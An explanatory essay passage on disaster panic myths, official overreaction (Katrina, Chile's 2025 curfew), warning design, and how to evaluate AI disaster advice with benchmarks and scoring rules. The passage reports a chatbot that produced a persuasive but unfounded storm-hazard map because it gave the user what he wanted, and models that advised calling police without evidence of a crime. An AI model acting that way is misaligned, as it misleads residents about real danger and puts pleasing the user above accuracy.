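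Officials can also cause the flight they fear. In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a football crowd of about 30,000 people behind locked exits, and 130 died. People had good reason to run from the gas, and Clarke objects to calling this a panic because doing so blames the crowd and draws attention away from the police.

It is harder to show that officials themselves panicked. *Fear of Fear* uses the phrase "panic panic" for the panicky feelings of officials who wrongly think the public is about to panic, and for the unwise decisions that tend to follow. But disaster researchers don't accept that a crowd panicked just because it ran, and the same standard should apply to officials. A mayor who calmly makes a terrible decision based on bad information has not panicked. The difference matters because an assistant can do little about a mayor's fear but may be able to correct the information.

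### How the newspapers covered New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina is the best-documented case of officials acting on an exaggerated picture of the public. Tierney and colleagues examined stories from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* between 29 August and 11 September 2005. The early stories covered the storm's damage, but reporters soon described residents in language normally used for riots, and then described the city as a war zone. Officials changed their response over the same days.

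| Dates in 2005 | In the newspapers | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 August | Flooding and damage, then the first looting stories | Governor Kathleen Blanco put search and rescue ahead of all other work |
| 31 August–1 September | Armed groups, and looters who "ran wild" | Blanco and the mayor ordered officers to pursue lawbreakers |
| 2 September | "Armed thugs" in control of the convention centre | Blanco warned that National Guard troops had rifles that were "locked and loaded" |
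| 3–13 September | A "war zone", with comparisons to Iraq | President Bush promised to restore order, and the deployment passed 72,000 troops, a record for an American natural disaster |

Some of the worst stories from the Superdome, including reports of multiple murders, turned out to be groundless, but they still affected how soldiers treated survivors. About 1,000 military police "stormed" the convention centre, in the words of one report. Hundreds of evacuees then had to be searched for guns, drugs and alcohol before going back inside to wait for buses.

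Tierney and colleagues conclude that media stories and rumours "clearly influenced" the decision to move police from rescue work to stopping looting, and that the decision affected stranded people's chances of survival. Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* similarly reports that by the third day after the levees broke, rumours of lawlessness had halted or delayed many recovery efforts.

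However, Tierney and colleagues called their analysis preliminary. They chose typical examples instead of counting stories, and newspaper stories can't show what the mayor had heard or why he acted. Some looting did happen, and they accepted that nobody had solid data on how much. They also didn't estimate how many people died because rescuers were busy elsewhere. But the order is hard to defend even if every report of a looted shop was true, because people were still trapped in flooded houses.

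### When police presence is reasonable

Burglary sometimes rises when an evacuation leaves a street without residents or police, so a patrol there may prevent losses. It may also persuade people to leave who would otherwise stay to guard their homes. Critics of elite panic can underestimate this risk and treat every patrol as a sign of panic.

Quarantelli's exception, the looting on St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo, shows what can happen when policing collapses. According to Tierney and colleagues' summary of his explanation, the storm left the police and the rest of the government almost powerless, and residents didn't expect official help or know when other help would come. The island also had high crime and deep resentments over class and race before the storm. Hugo did severe damage elsewhere too, but large-scale looting broke out only on St. Croix.

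All these conditions occurred together, so the case of one island isn't enough to tell which mattered most. But guards would address only the lack of policing. An official can also tell residents by radio when water will arrive, and then deliver it. President Bush made a similar point while promising to restore order in New Orleans: "to make sure there's less violence, we've got to get food to people."

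When an official proposes a patrol, an assistant should therefore ask which streets are empty, what officers have confirmed there, and what the officers sent on patrol would otherwise be doing. Having two officers drive through an evacuated district at night is a sensible precaution, but sending most of a police force to guard shops while rescue calls go unanswered is much closer to what Clarke and Chess had in mind.

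### Chile's curfew

On the afternoon of 25 February 2025, a high-voltage line in northern Chile shut down and set off a chain of failures. The blackout reached 98% of households, in 14 of the country's 16 regions, according to DKKV, a German disaster-prevention organisation. The government declared a state of emergency, imposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and mobilised 3,000 troops.

Interior Minister Carolina Tohá stated the aim broadly, saying that the first concern was "to ensure people's safety" (Newsday, 2025). The outage had also stranded commuters and knocked out mobile service. AméricaEconomía's *Chile declares state of catastrophe and curfew due to massive power outage* (2025) reports that the head of the grid operator had no estimate of when the power would return. The government therefore had to decide without knowing whether the blackout would last one night or several.

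A curfew imposed for "people's safety" could be meant to protect them from crime, traffic or something else, and each purpose would need different evidence. A curfew to prevent looting needs confirmed break-ins, or at least a record of looting in the same districts during earlier blackouts, while dark streets, dead traffic signals and many people trying to get home are enough to justify one to prevent road deaths. One night's curfew in Chile seems defensible on road-safety grounds.

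The aftermath doesn't show whether the curfew worked. MercoPress' *Deaths and robbery reported during Chile's blackout* (2025) mentions one armed robbery. That is very little crime for a national blackout, but supporters could say the troops prevented more, and critics could say there would have been little anyway. Tierney and colleagues describe the same circular reasoning in American disaster news, where reporters announce that the National Guard has arrived to prevent looting, and the Guard gets the credit when none occurs.

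Police logs from the hours between the power failure and 10 p.m. would be better evidence, because the power was off then but the curfew had not begun. Officials could compare them with logs from the same hours on the previous Tuesday. Comparing regions would help less, because the curfew covered the same 14 regions as the blackout, so officials could not separate their effects.

Tohá said three people who depended on electrical equipment had died, and that officials would examine whether the outage was responsible. If it was, some of the 3,000 troops could have done more good delivering batteries and oxygen cylinders than stopping cars. Any curfew in a blackout should let people travel for medical reasons or to check on a neighbour. Otherwise, a roadblock could stop the son in Ohio from driving his mother to hospital.

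The curfew had a fixed end time of 6 a.m. MercoPress reported that the blackout lasted ten hours. Since it began in the afternoon, it would have been over by 4 a.m. Most homes had power again on Wednesday, according to *Power restored to most homes after Chile's massive blackout* (2025). Lifting the curfew at 4 a.m. would have helped few people, so 6 a.m. was a reasonable time to end it. Extending it to a second night would have required a new decision and new evidence.

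### What a warning should contain

An official who has decided to warn the public still has to write the message. Sutton and Kuligowski reviewed the research on short warnings in 2019 and consulted 17 experienced practitioners. Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025), in *CrisiText*, summarise the five goals they arrived at:

- get people's attention;
- make the message easy to understand, and name the threat and the place;
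- make it believable by using a source that people know and trust;
- remove anything ambiguous;
- say exactly what people should do, so that they act instead of searching for more information.

None of the five is to keep people calm. Suppose that a river will probably flood part of a town within two hours. A warning of under 300 characters could meet all five goals:

> Marsh County Emergency Management: Flood warning for all homes between River Road and Mill Street. Water may block the roads out by 8 p.m. Leave now by Hill Road, on foot if you have no car. The school on Hill Road is open as a shelter. Don't enter moving water. Next update at 7 p.m.

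The message conveys urgency with a time and an instruction rather than adjectives such as "catastrophic". Because it names the streets, everyone else knows they can stay where they are, which keeps Hill Road clearer. In a blackout many phones will not receive the message, so officials should also broadcast it on the radio and send people to knock on doors.

Too little alarm can also kill people. In 1977, a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room when staff began telling them to leave, and most filed calmly towards the exits. Clarke writes that more would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner. The building's poor layout also contributed, but officials should know from this fire that people can be calm and still be in danger.

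### Whether to wait for certainty

Fear of a false alarm is a better reason for officials to delay a warning than fear of panic, because residents may ignore the next warning if the flood doesn't come. The size of this effect is disputed, so it helps to work out how large it would have to be to justify waiting.

Let *p* be the chance that the flood comes. Let *g* be the extra share of residents who get out if the warning goes out now instead of later, and let *d* be the fall in the share who respond to the next warning if this one proves false. To give waiting the best possible case, assume that it always avoids a false alarm and that an equally dangerous flood is certain to come one day. Warning now protects an extra *p* × *g* of the residents, on average, in this flood and costs (1 − *p*) × *d* in the next. Waiting is better only if

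*d* > *p* × *g* / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the chance of a flood is 30%, and 60% of residents will get out if officials warn them now but only 30% if officials wait an hour and a half. For waiting to be the better choice, *d* would have to exceed 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 13 percentage points, which means a single false alarm would have to stop more than one resident in eight from heeding the next warning.

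If the chance of a flood is only 5%, a fall of 1.6 points is enough to justify waiting. An official might then tell people that flooding is possible and ask them to pack, and order an evacuation only if the forecast gets worse. An assistant should ask for the forecast before it says anything about false alarms.

False reassurance can also make the public distrust officials. Clarke describes how the US Army, while destroying its old chemical weapons, said that none of the chemicals could escape. When mustard gas and sarin did escape, the Army said there had been no danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Some may have distrusted it already, but Clarke reasonably worries that people might not believe the Army about a serious leak. After a false alarm, an official should explain what the forecast was when the warning went out and what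 changed afterwards.

### Warnings and graphics made with AI

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in the region used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten Alabama. He published the graphic, but it was wrong. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, describes the case in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026). She says the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

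This official wanted to get people's attention, not keep them calm, and he got a persuasive map that was not based on a sound forecast. Such a map can cause needless alarm, and it can also lead residents just outside the shaded area to conclude that they are safe. An assistant should draw a hazard map only from official forecast data, and should say so if it has none. It should also check its written answers against official data, because assistants without live alerts can miss a danger altogether, as Fadurudeen found.

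Most emergency management agencies do not let their employees use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many employees already use it. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule that AI output must be checked, because staff hide their use and nobody reviews the result. Emergency managers also often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs, and AI could help with both problems.

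Gonella and colleagues built CrisiText to train models for this job. They took 17,771 emergencies from the US government's archive of public alerts and from a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each emergency into a sequence of events and wrote a warning for each event, producing 104,454 warnings. Its instructions included the rules on tone and the federal government's safety advice. The model also wrote about 300,000 versions with a deliberately bad tone, bad advice or both, so that other models could learn the difference.

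Two experts in crisis communication checked 1,000 of the good messages. They found wrong advice in five and made small edits to another 38. That is a low error rate for a first draft, but if the other messages are similar, about 520 of the 104,454 contain wrong advice, and one bad alert can reach a whole county in seconds.

In the paper's landslide example, the original alert warned that soaked ground had raised the risk of landslides in western Washington, especially around the bluffs at Mukilteo. The first good message mentions heavy rain and saturated ground but not landslides or Mukilteo, and it tells people to move indoors. The model wrote a separate message for each event, and the landslide risk came later in the sequence. People living below a bluff needed to know about that risk at once, and they may not be safe indoors.

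The instructions also told the model to "avoid alarming terms". One of the experts' edits changed "loud explosion" to "explosion", which removed no important information. But a model that learns to avoid alarm might also cut "leave now or you could drown", which residents need to read. It would be safer to tell the model to avoid exaggeration and to state the worst likely consequence plainly.

Gonella and colleagues then trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 models on the dataset. When a model had to write about a type of emergency missing from its training data, giving it the safety instructions was essential. Power cuts are not among the dataset's 13 types of emergency, and Gonella and colleagues left out the official advice on them, so an official who uses such a model in a blackout should paste in the rules on generators, food and medical devices. Crowd workers preferred the good messages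 to the bad ones, but that doesn't show whether anyone would have left home after reading the good ones.

### Models that predict panic

Some researchers want to forecast the public's emotions for officials. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology-driven LLM Agents for Explainable Panic Prediction on Social Media*, built PsychoAgent from tweets about Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The system uses a person's posts from before the storm to estimate their personality, usual mood, interests and tone. A language model then plays that person, rates how threatened they would feel, and writes the tweet they would probably post. If a second model classifies that tweet as panic, the system predicts that the person will panic.

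Liu and colleagues tested these predictions against labels on real tweets from after the storm. A language model proposed the first labels, 100 people checked them in three rounds, and a smaller model labelled the rest. One panic tweet was enough to label a user as panicked. PsychoAgent's predictions matched the labels for 86% of users.

These labels measure how frightened people's posts sound, not whether anyone panicked in the disaster researchers' sense. The woman who smelled smoke on the stairs would count as panicked if she had posted "I'm terrified, there's smoke everywhere" while she was waking her neighbours. In the test, 630 of the 1,813 users (35%) had the panic label. An official who saw that figure could easily conclude that a third of the public had lost control.

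The one-tweet rule also makes errors more likely for people who post a lot. Suppose the labelling model wrongly marks 2% of calm tweets as panic, and its errors are independent. Someone who posts *n* calm tweets then has a probability of

1 − 0.98^*n*

of being labelled as panicked. For ten tweets that is 18%, and for 50 it is 64%. People who post constantly about road closures and shelters may therefore look more panicked than people who post nothing.

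The 86% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that always predicted "no panic" would have been right for 65% of the test users. The figure would also be misleading in a population where few people panic. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users are panicking, and the system correctly classifies 87% of both groups, which is close to its average in the test. It would flag 870 users who are panicking and 12,870 who are not, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right.

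A newer system, PanicCognitivePath, also predicts when people will become frightened. *When Cognitive Graphs Meet LLMs* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's panic time as the moment "panic arousal" first becomes visible, and finds the peak by adding up the people in that state. In the Sandy data, the predicted number at the peak was off by about 7%. But the peak is still a count of people labelled as panicked, so officials should not read its timing as the hour when disorder will break out.

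The paper's introduction describes panicked people as possible "secondary hazard sources", which encourages that reading. If a model forecasts more fear after a warning, an official might delay the warning or send police when fear is predicted to peak. But fear is a normal response to a hurricane, and a rise in frightened posts more likely means people need information. The official should find out what those people are asking for and answer them.

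Sorting posts by content is more useful for that. Researchers at Texas A&M University are developing a language model that labels posts by type of event, whether they contain useful information, and the kind of help or damage they mention. Officials have not yet used it in a disaster, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026). A rescuer can act on a post that says "water in my kitchen, grandmother upstairs, Mill Street", whether its author sounds calm or terrified. Someone still has to confirm the report, because these tools can't determine whether it is true.

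### "Should I wait until the shops have guards?"

Suppose the emergency manager of Marsh County asks an assistant for advice at 6:10 p.m. on the second evening of a blackout. The river will probably flood the streets below Mill Street at about 8 p.m. A councillor has told her that looters are emptying the town centre, and he wants 12 of the county's 20 officers outside the shops before the flood warning goes out, so that people don't panic. She pastes in the incident log and the river forecast. The log lists one break-in confirmed by an officer, five calls repeating a looting story without an address, and 14 households near the river that nobody can reach by phone.

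Before it answers, the assistant should work out what the guards would cost. If officers work in pairs and each visit takes 40 minutes, 12 officers can visit 18 households in two hours. It could reply:

> I'd send the flood warning now, because people near the river have less than two hours and I see nothing in your log to suggest that a warning would cause disorder. I can draft it for you to check. The log has one confirmed break-in, at the pharmacy at 4:50 p.m., and five unconfirmed calls. Keeping twelve officers outside the shops until 8 p.m. would mean about 18 fewer visits to homes, and 14 households by the river may not get the warning unless someone knocks. I'd start by asking shop owners to lock up and to report only what they see themselves. If you want police there too, one pair could guard the pharmacy, which would mean about three fewer visits. I'd add a second pair only if an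 officer confirms another break-in and the 14 households are safe. I'd end the patrol at 8 p.m. unless there's a new confirmed incident, and sooner if the river rises faster than forecast. You and the police chief know things I can't see from here, and where the officers go is your decision. Does anyone in those 14 homes need help to leave?

The assistant doesn't call the councillor's story false, because one break-in is real and there may be others. The pharmacy is also worth more protection than most shops, since people may need its medicines during a long blackout. If the log had listed six confirmed break-ins and no one waiting for rescue, the assistant should have recommended more officers in the town centre. The warning should go out at once in either case, because it doesn't depend on where the police are.

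The manager may reject the advice. Only people with the legal authority to do so should decide to issue a warning, order an evacuation, impose a curfew, move officers off rescue work or use force. Residents can question those people afterwards and vote them out. An assistant should not send an alert by itself, even if it has access to the alert system. If the manager decides to post all 12 officers at the shops, the assistant should state its objection once, then help her write the order with an end time and find volunteers to knock on the 14 doors.

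## How to test the advice

The reply to the emergency manager of Marsh County would help only if an assistant gave it and she acted on it with two hours left. Most existing tests of disaster advice measure whether a model knows facts about disasters, which is easier to test.

### Tests of disaster knowledge

*DisasterQA* (Rawat, 2024) contains 707 multiple-choice questions, such as what causes a tsunami, taken from online quizzes, documents and videos. Five models of the time, including GPT-4o, answered roughly 70% to 86% correctly. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The smallest, a version of Llama 3.1, got about 73% right but gave its chosen answers an average probability of 97%. When the instructions warned that people might die if an answer was wrong, Gemini 1.5 Flash left 73 questions unanswered. Rawat excluded unanswered questions from the accuracy figures, so they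 did not lower Gemini's score.

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 that need a written answer. Twenty models answered under three conditions. In "Base", they received only the question. In "Golden", they also received a passage containing the answer. In "Mix", the condition closest to a web search, they received that passage shuffled together with four others that looked relevant but weren't.

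| Model | Multiple choice: Base | Mix | Golden | Key facts in written answers: Base | Mix | Golden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 80.3% | 89.8% | 98.1% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

These scores are high, but the four irrelevant passages raised GPT-5.2's multiple-choice errors from 7 to 66 out of 2,000. Gemma's written answers were less complete with the mixed passages than with no passage.

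Experts broke 200 reference answers into separate facts, and annotators scored each model's written answers by counting how many of those facts they included. This method detects omissions but doesn't penalize anything a model adds. An answer could list every fact about flood shelters, add that the people in them are dangerous, and still score 100%.

The questions in Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues' *RESPONSE* (2025) are closer to what a user might ask. Members of the public looked at photographs of disasters and wrote what the main problem was, what was missing, and what to do immediately, after a week and after a month. They produced 1,789 sets of annotations, and two environmental engineers checked a sample. Fifty other people compared GPT-4's answers with the human ones, using 100 pairs for each time frame. They preferred to follow GPT-4's advice in 37% of the immediate cases and 58% of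 the one-week cases.

The 37% measures which answers evaluators preferred, although Diallo and colleagues describe it as a measure of correctness. An answer can lose the comparison and still be right. In one example, a flood near a river had disrupted transport. The human answer recommended announcing the news, and GPT-4's recommended seeking higher ground. GPT-4's answer lost, probably because the question was about transport, though anyone standing by the river would have been safer following it. When evaluators compared two human answers, they had no clear preference about 70% of the time. Standard automatic measures, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

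### What a high score leaves out

A model could answer all of these questions correctly and still tell the woman whose father needed oxygen to keep quiet when her neighbour knocked. None of the three tests is designed to measure how a model judges a stranger, a rumour or an official's claim about looters, and we can't assume that a model with one ability has the other. Chen and colleagues found that a model's rank on a test of general knowledge did not reliably predict its rank on disaster questions, and judging people has even less in common with disaster knowledge than general knowledge does. The doorbell-camera study showed this gap, since models often recommended calling the police without having identified a crime.

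Multiple-choice questions also hide omissions, because the right action is already on the page. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 100 medical cases and counted both harmful recommendations and missing ones. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical adviser who did nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. A disaster test needs the same comparison, because telling someone whose ventilator is failing to "follow official guidance" may look safe but is close to doing nothing.

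Some newer tests measure more than recall. *DisasterBench* (2026) tests planning, such as combining several tools into a disaster-response workflow, but cautions in its ethics statement against treating the systems it evaluates as ready for use.

### Changing one detail at a time

Matched scenarios, which are test questions that are identical except for one detail, can show what a model's judgement of people depends on. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble reaching care, and whether a friend had offered false reassurance or raised a false alarm. In cases where doctors accepted two levels of urgency, a friend's comment raised the share of changed recommendations from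 3.3% to 13.3%. During a disaster, a cousin's story about looters could easily have a similar effect on an assistant's advice.

Bias is hard to rule out. In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference by race, but their data were compatible with the system missing urgent cases anywhere from 8 points less often to 14 points more often for Black patients.

The base case for a disaster test might be a knock at the door on the second night of a blackout. Only some changes to this case should affect the assistant's answer.

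| Detail that varies | What should stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbourhood's name or racial make-up | The whole answer | Nothing |
| How long the street has been empty and unpatrolled | Advice on generators and evacuation orders | The estimated risk of burglary |
| The asker: a resident, a shopkeeper or an emergency manager | The estimated risk on that street | The recommended action |
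| The report: a rumour, a first-hand account or a police record | Advice to obey an evacuation order | The estimated risk, and precautions that depend on it |

The neighbourhoods should have invented names and the same flood risk, so that there is no good reason for a model to treat them differently. With two neighbourhoods, three askers and three kinds of report, each base case has 18 versions. Testers should also change details that should not affect the advice, such as the user's spelling. When Wu and colleagues changed details that doctors had judged irrelevant, every model they tested did worse.

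If the model gives its estimates as numbers, testers can work out how much weight it put on a report. Suppose it raises the chance of looting nearby from 2% to 10% because of a rumour. The likelihood ratio this implies is

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4,

whereas the ratio for a rumour in the earlier example was only 1.19. The model has treated gossip as much stronger evidence than it is.

The format of a test question can matter as much as its content. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), five models judged the same asthma emergency in two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered in its own words, but in none of 25 when it had to choose one of four letters.

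Free text is not the better format in general. On the 60 cases from Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, six models did slightly worse in free text (78.7% correct) than in the original format (81.8%). Part of the difference came from fitting prose answers into four categories. In the emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A disaster test would have the same problem, because a careless grader could record "stay for now, but leave if water reaches the road" as "stay". Testers should write the questions as users would, allow follow-up questions, grade the conditions as part of the advice, and repeat some cases in another format to see whether the results hold.

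### Cases from calm and disorderly events

Test cases should include both calm events, such as New York's 2003 blackout, and disorderly ones, such as the city's 1977 blackout and the aftermath of Hurricane Hugo on St. Croix. They should also include calm events followed by contractor fraud or violence at home, because an assistant that learned only to expect peaceful streets would fail in those cases.

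Suppose 20 of 100 test cases involve a real danger from other people. An assistant that always trusts everyone gets 80% right but misses every danger. Testers should therefore report both the share of real dangers the assistant missed and the share of harmless situations it treated as dangerous. These error rates are 100% and 0% for an assistant that always trusts people, and 0% and 100% for one that always raises the alarm. Both assistants have an average error rate of 50%, the same as guessing at random.

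Each test case must include the evidence that people had at the time. If a question says only that the lights are out in New York, the best answer is the same for the 1977 and 2003 blackouts. The question should describe the shuttered businesses, the state of the police and what the user has seen, but leave out names and dates so that the model can't answer by recalling how the event ended.

Raters should judge the advice by what the user could have known at the time, not by what happened later. Even during the 1977 blackout, very few New Yorkers looted, so someone who turned away a neighbour carrying a torch probably made a mistake.

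### Scoring a 2% risk

When an assistant gives a probability, testers can compare it with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the burglary happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

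When the true chance *p* is 2%, the expected Brier score of any forecast is at least *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0196. An alarmist forecast of 30% adds 0.0784 to that, while a completely trusting forecast of 0% adds only 0.0004. The added penalty for this much alarm is therefore about 200 times the added penalty for complete trust.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats, on average, any forecast above twice the true chance. If the true risk of a burglary were 2%, an assistant that called it impossible would outscore one that put the risk at 5%. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives similar examples and argues that meteorologists should stop using the score.

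The logarithmic score is the main alternative. Its expected value, again with lower being better, is

−*p* ln *f* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between forecasts, so 0.1% and 2% are far apart. A forecast of zero for something that can happen has an infinite expected penalty.

Neither score takes account of what the user does with the forecast. Let *a* be the harm from an unnecessary precaution and *m* the harm from missing a real danger. Taking the precaution makes sense when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pm*, which means when the risk is above

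*a* / (*a* + *m*).

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out the same relation between harms and thresholds. Suppose, using invented figures, that locking the door unnecessarily causes 1 unit of harm and leaving it unlocked for a burglar causes 199. The user should lock up if the risk is above 0.5%. If refusing to speak to a harmless neighbour who has a generator causes 10 units and opening the door to a robber causes 90, the user should refuse only if the risk is above 10%. The table assumes that the true risk is 2% in both decisions and that the user acts on the forecast.

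| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected harm: locking the door | Expected harm: answering the knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | Infinite | 3.98 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.139 | 3.98 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.0205 | 0.110 | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.0980 | 0.374 | 0.98 | 9.8 |

The naive forecasts lead the user to leave the door unlocked, and the alarmist one leads her to turn the neighbour away. Only the 2% and 5% forecasts lead to the better choice both times. The harm columns don't distinguish between these two, so testers should use the logarithmic score for stated probabilities and the harm-weighted loss for the advice. Many answers will contain no number, so testers can score only their advice.

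The Brier and logarithmic scores both add up the losses from bad decisions over every possible threshold, but they weight the thresholds differently. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that the Brier score weights them all equally. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the logarithmic score's weight for a threshold *c* as 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). That is about 201 for the door lock's 0.5% threshold and only 4 for a 50% threshold, so the logarithmic score gives more weight to decisions about rare but serious harm. Testers can also choose the weights themselves, as in *Weighted Brier Score* (2024).

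If an assistant gives a burglary a 0% chance and one follows, the infinite penalty makes its average score infinite, however good its other forecasts were. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) acknowledges this criticism but still prefers the logarithmic score for rare events, such as drought in Britain. Testers could reasonably compromise by treating every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, provided they set this limit before they see any results.

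### Who should set the weights

Experts can estimate how often an unlocked door leads to a burglary, but they have no special authority to decide how bad a stolen television is compared with a frightened night alone, or with the police stopping a neighbour for no reason. A panel of people who would live with the consequences should set those weights. It should include residents who have been burgled, who depend on medical equipment, who have left a violent partner, or whose neighbours often call the police on them. An independent body should choose the panel, because a developer could pick weights that make its own product look better.

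The panel should publish its weights before the test. Testers can then recalculate the results with other plausible weights. If this reverses the ranking of two assistants, the testers should report that neither is better overall.

In Wu and colleagues' medical test, three doctors rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. They rated only medical harm and ignored money. That is sensible for a consultation, but a disaster test that did the same would leave out most burglary and fraud.

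The number of people who ask a question also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example that combines failure rates on teenagers' mental-health questions with estimates of how many teenagers ask them, how common each problem is and how serious a bad answer would be. Under this approach, a 1% failure rate on a question that 40,000 people ask can do more harm than a 20% failure rate on a question that 50 people ask. The estimates are uncertain, so testers should publish the failure rates alongside the combined results.

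A good answer also has parts that a test of a single decision would miss. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) gave models 718 conversations about personal crises, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The criteria reward useful support, so a refusal scores low. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%, while replies by clinicians met 98.7%. A similar list for the man with a hole in his roof could give credit for mentioning the tarpaulin, the licence check and the written contract, with more weight on the steps that protect him most.

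### Trials with real users

Good advice can still fail if people don't ask the right question or don't follow the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised trial, found that models that did well alone gave members of the public little help with medical decisions. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who cite the trial, say that people in such studies leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

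Professionals have similar trouble. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors work through six cases each, some without AI and some with access to GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked. Doctors did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it exchanged messages with it fewer than two times per case on average and often left out its good recommendations. If they had added all of those recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. Someone reading advice on a phone during a blackout is likely to miss even more.

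Average results can also hide the harm done by wrong answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses three tasks in which people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong, however, people with AI help did worse than people without it. Researchers running a disaster trial should therefore have the assistant give some wrong answers, such as repeating a false looting story, and report separately how often users notice. They should do this only in a simulation and tell participants afterwards which answers were wrong.

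Researchers cannot ethically test advice by withholding a flood warning from half a town, but they could ask volunteers to work through a simulated blackout at home, some using an AI assistant, some an official leaflet, and others whatever they would normally use. The researchers could record where each volunteer put the generator, whom they phoned, how long they took to decide, and what they did when an actor knocked on the door. They could also run simulations in virtual reality. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) cites a virtual-reality study that recorded people's evacuation routes and decision times, but notes that such results still need checking against real environments.

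A trial during a real event could compare two versions of an answer that experts consider equally safe, such as one that gives the reason before the instruction and one that gives it after. People would agree to take part beforehand, and everyone would get the same alerts and emergency numbers. Researchers could measure whether users understood the advice, left before the evacuation deadline or needed rescue, and would stop the trial early if one version did worse. They should not send follow-up questions about a violent partner to a phone the partner may read.

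### Preparing the cases and the raters

A full test should be ready before storm season. Its cases can come from police logs, official reviews of past disasters, questions that users have agreed to share, and recorded alerts. Someone has to save the alerts as they appear, because the National Weather Service's feed lists mainly active ones.

Wu and colleagues show one way to turn such records into test cases. They started with 4,356 real consultations, picked out 149, changed details that might identify a patient, and kept 100 that every reviewing specialist approved. They published some cases and kept the rest private, so that a model could not score well just because it had seen the answers. To check that this worked, they trained two models on the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

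Testers must also define each failure before they see any answers. For the two mistakes about people, the definitions could be:

- **Unjustified alarm:** the answer treats a person or place as dangerous without evidence in the case, and the user could lose help or come to physical harm as a result.
- **Naive trust:** the answer tells the user to rely on someone without a check that the case makes easy, such as asking a neighbour's house number or calling a licensing board.

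Some instructions are so dangerous that nothing else in the answer can make up for them. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) lists twelve for first aid, including moving someone with a suspected spinal injury incorrectly, and gives any answer containing one of them at most 1 out of 5. A list for disasters might include telling people to run a generator in a garage, ignore an evacuation order or stop strangers with a gun, and saying there are no alerts without having checked.

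At least three experts and three residents should rate each answer without knowing which assistant wrote it. The experts, who should include an emergency manager, a disaster researcher and someone who works with survivors of domestic violence, judge whether the answer is accurate and safe. The residents judge whether they could follow the advice with what they have at home, and whether it describes people like their neighbours fairly.

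Raters can agree often and still be unreliable. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 answers as dangerous, but not the same five. They agree on 90 answers, which sounds good, yet they don't agree on a single dangerous one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

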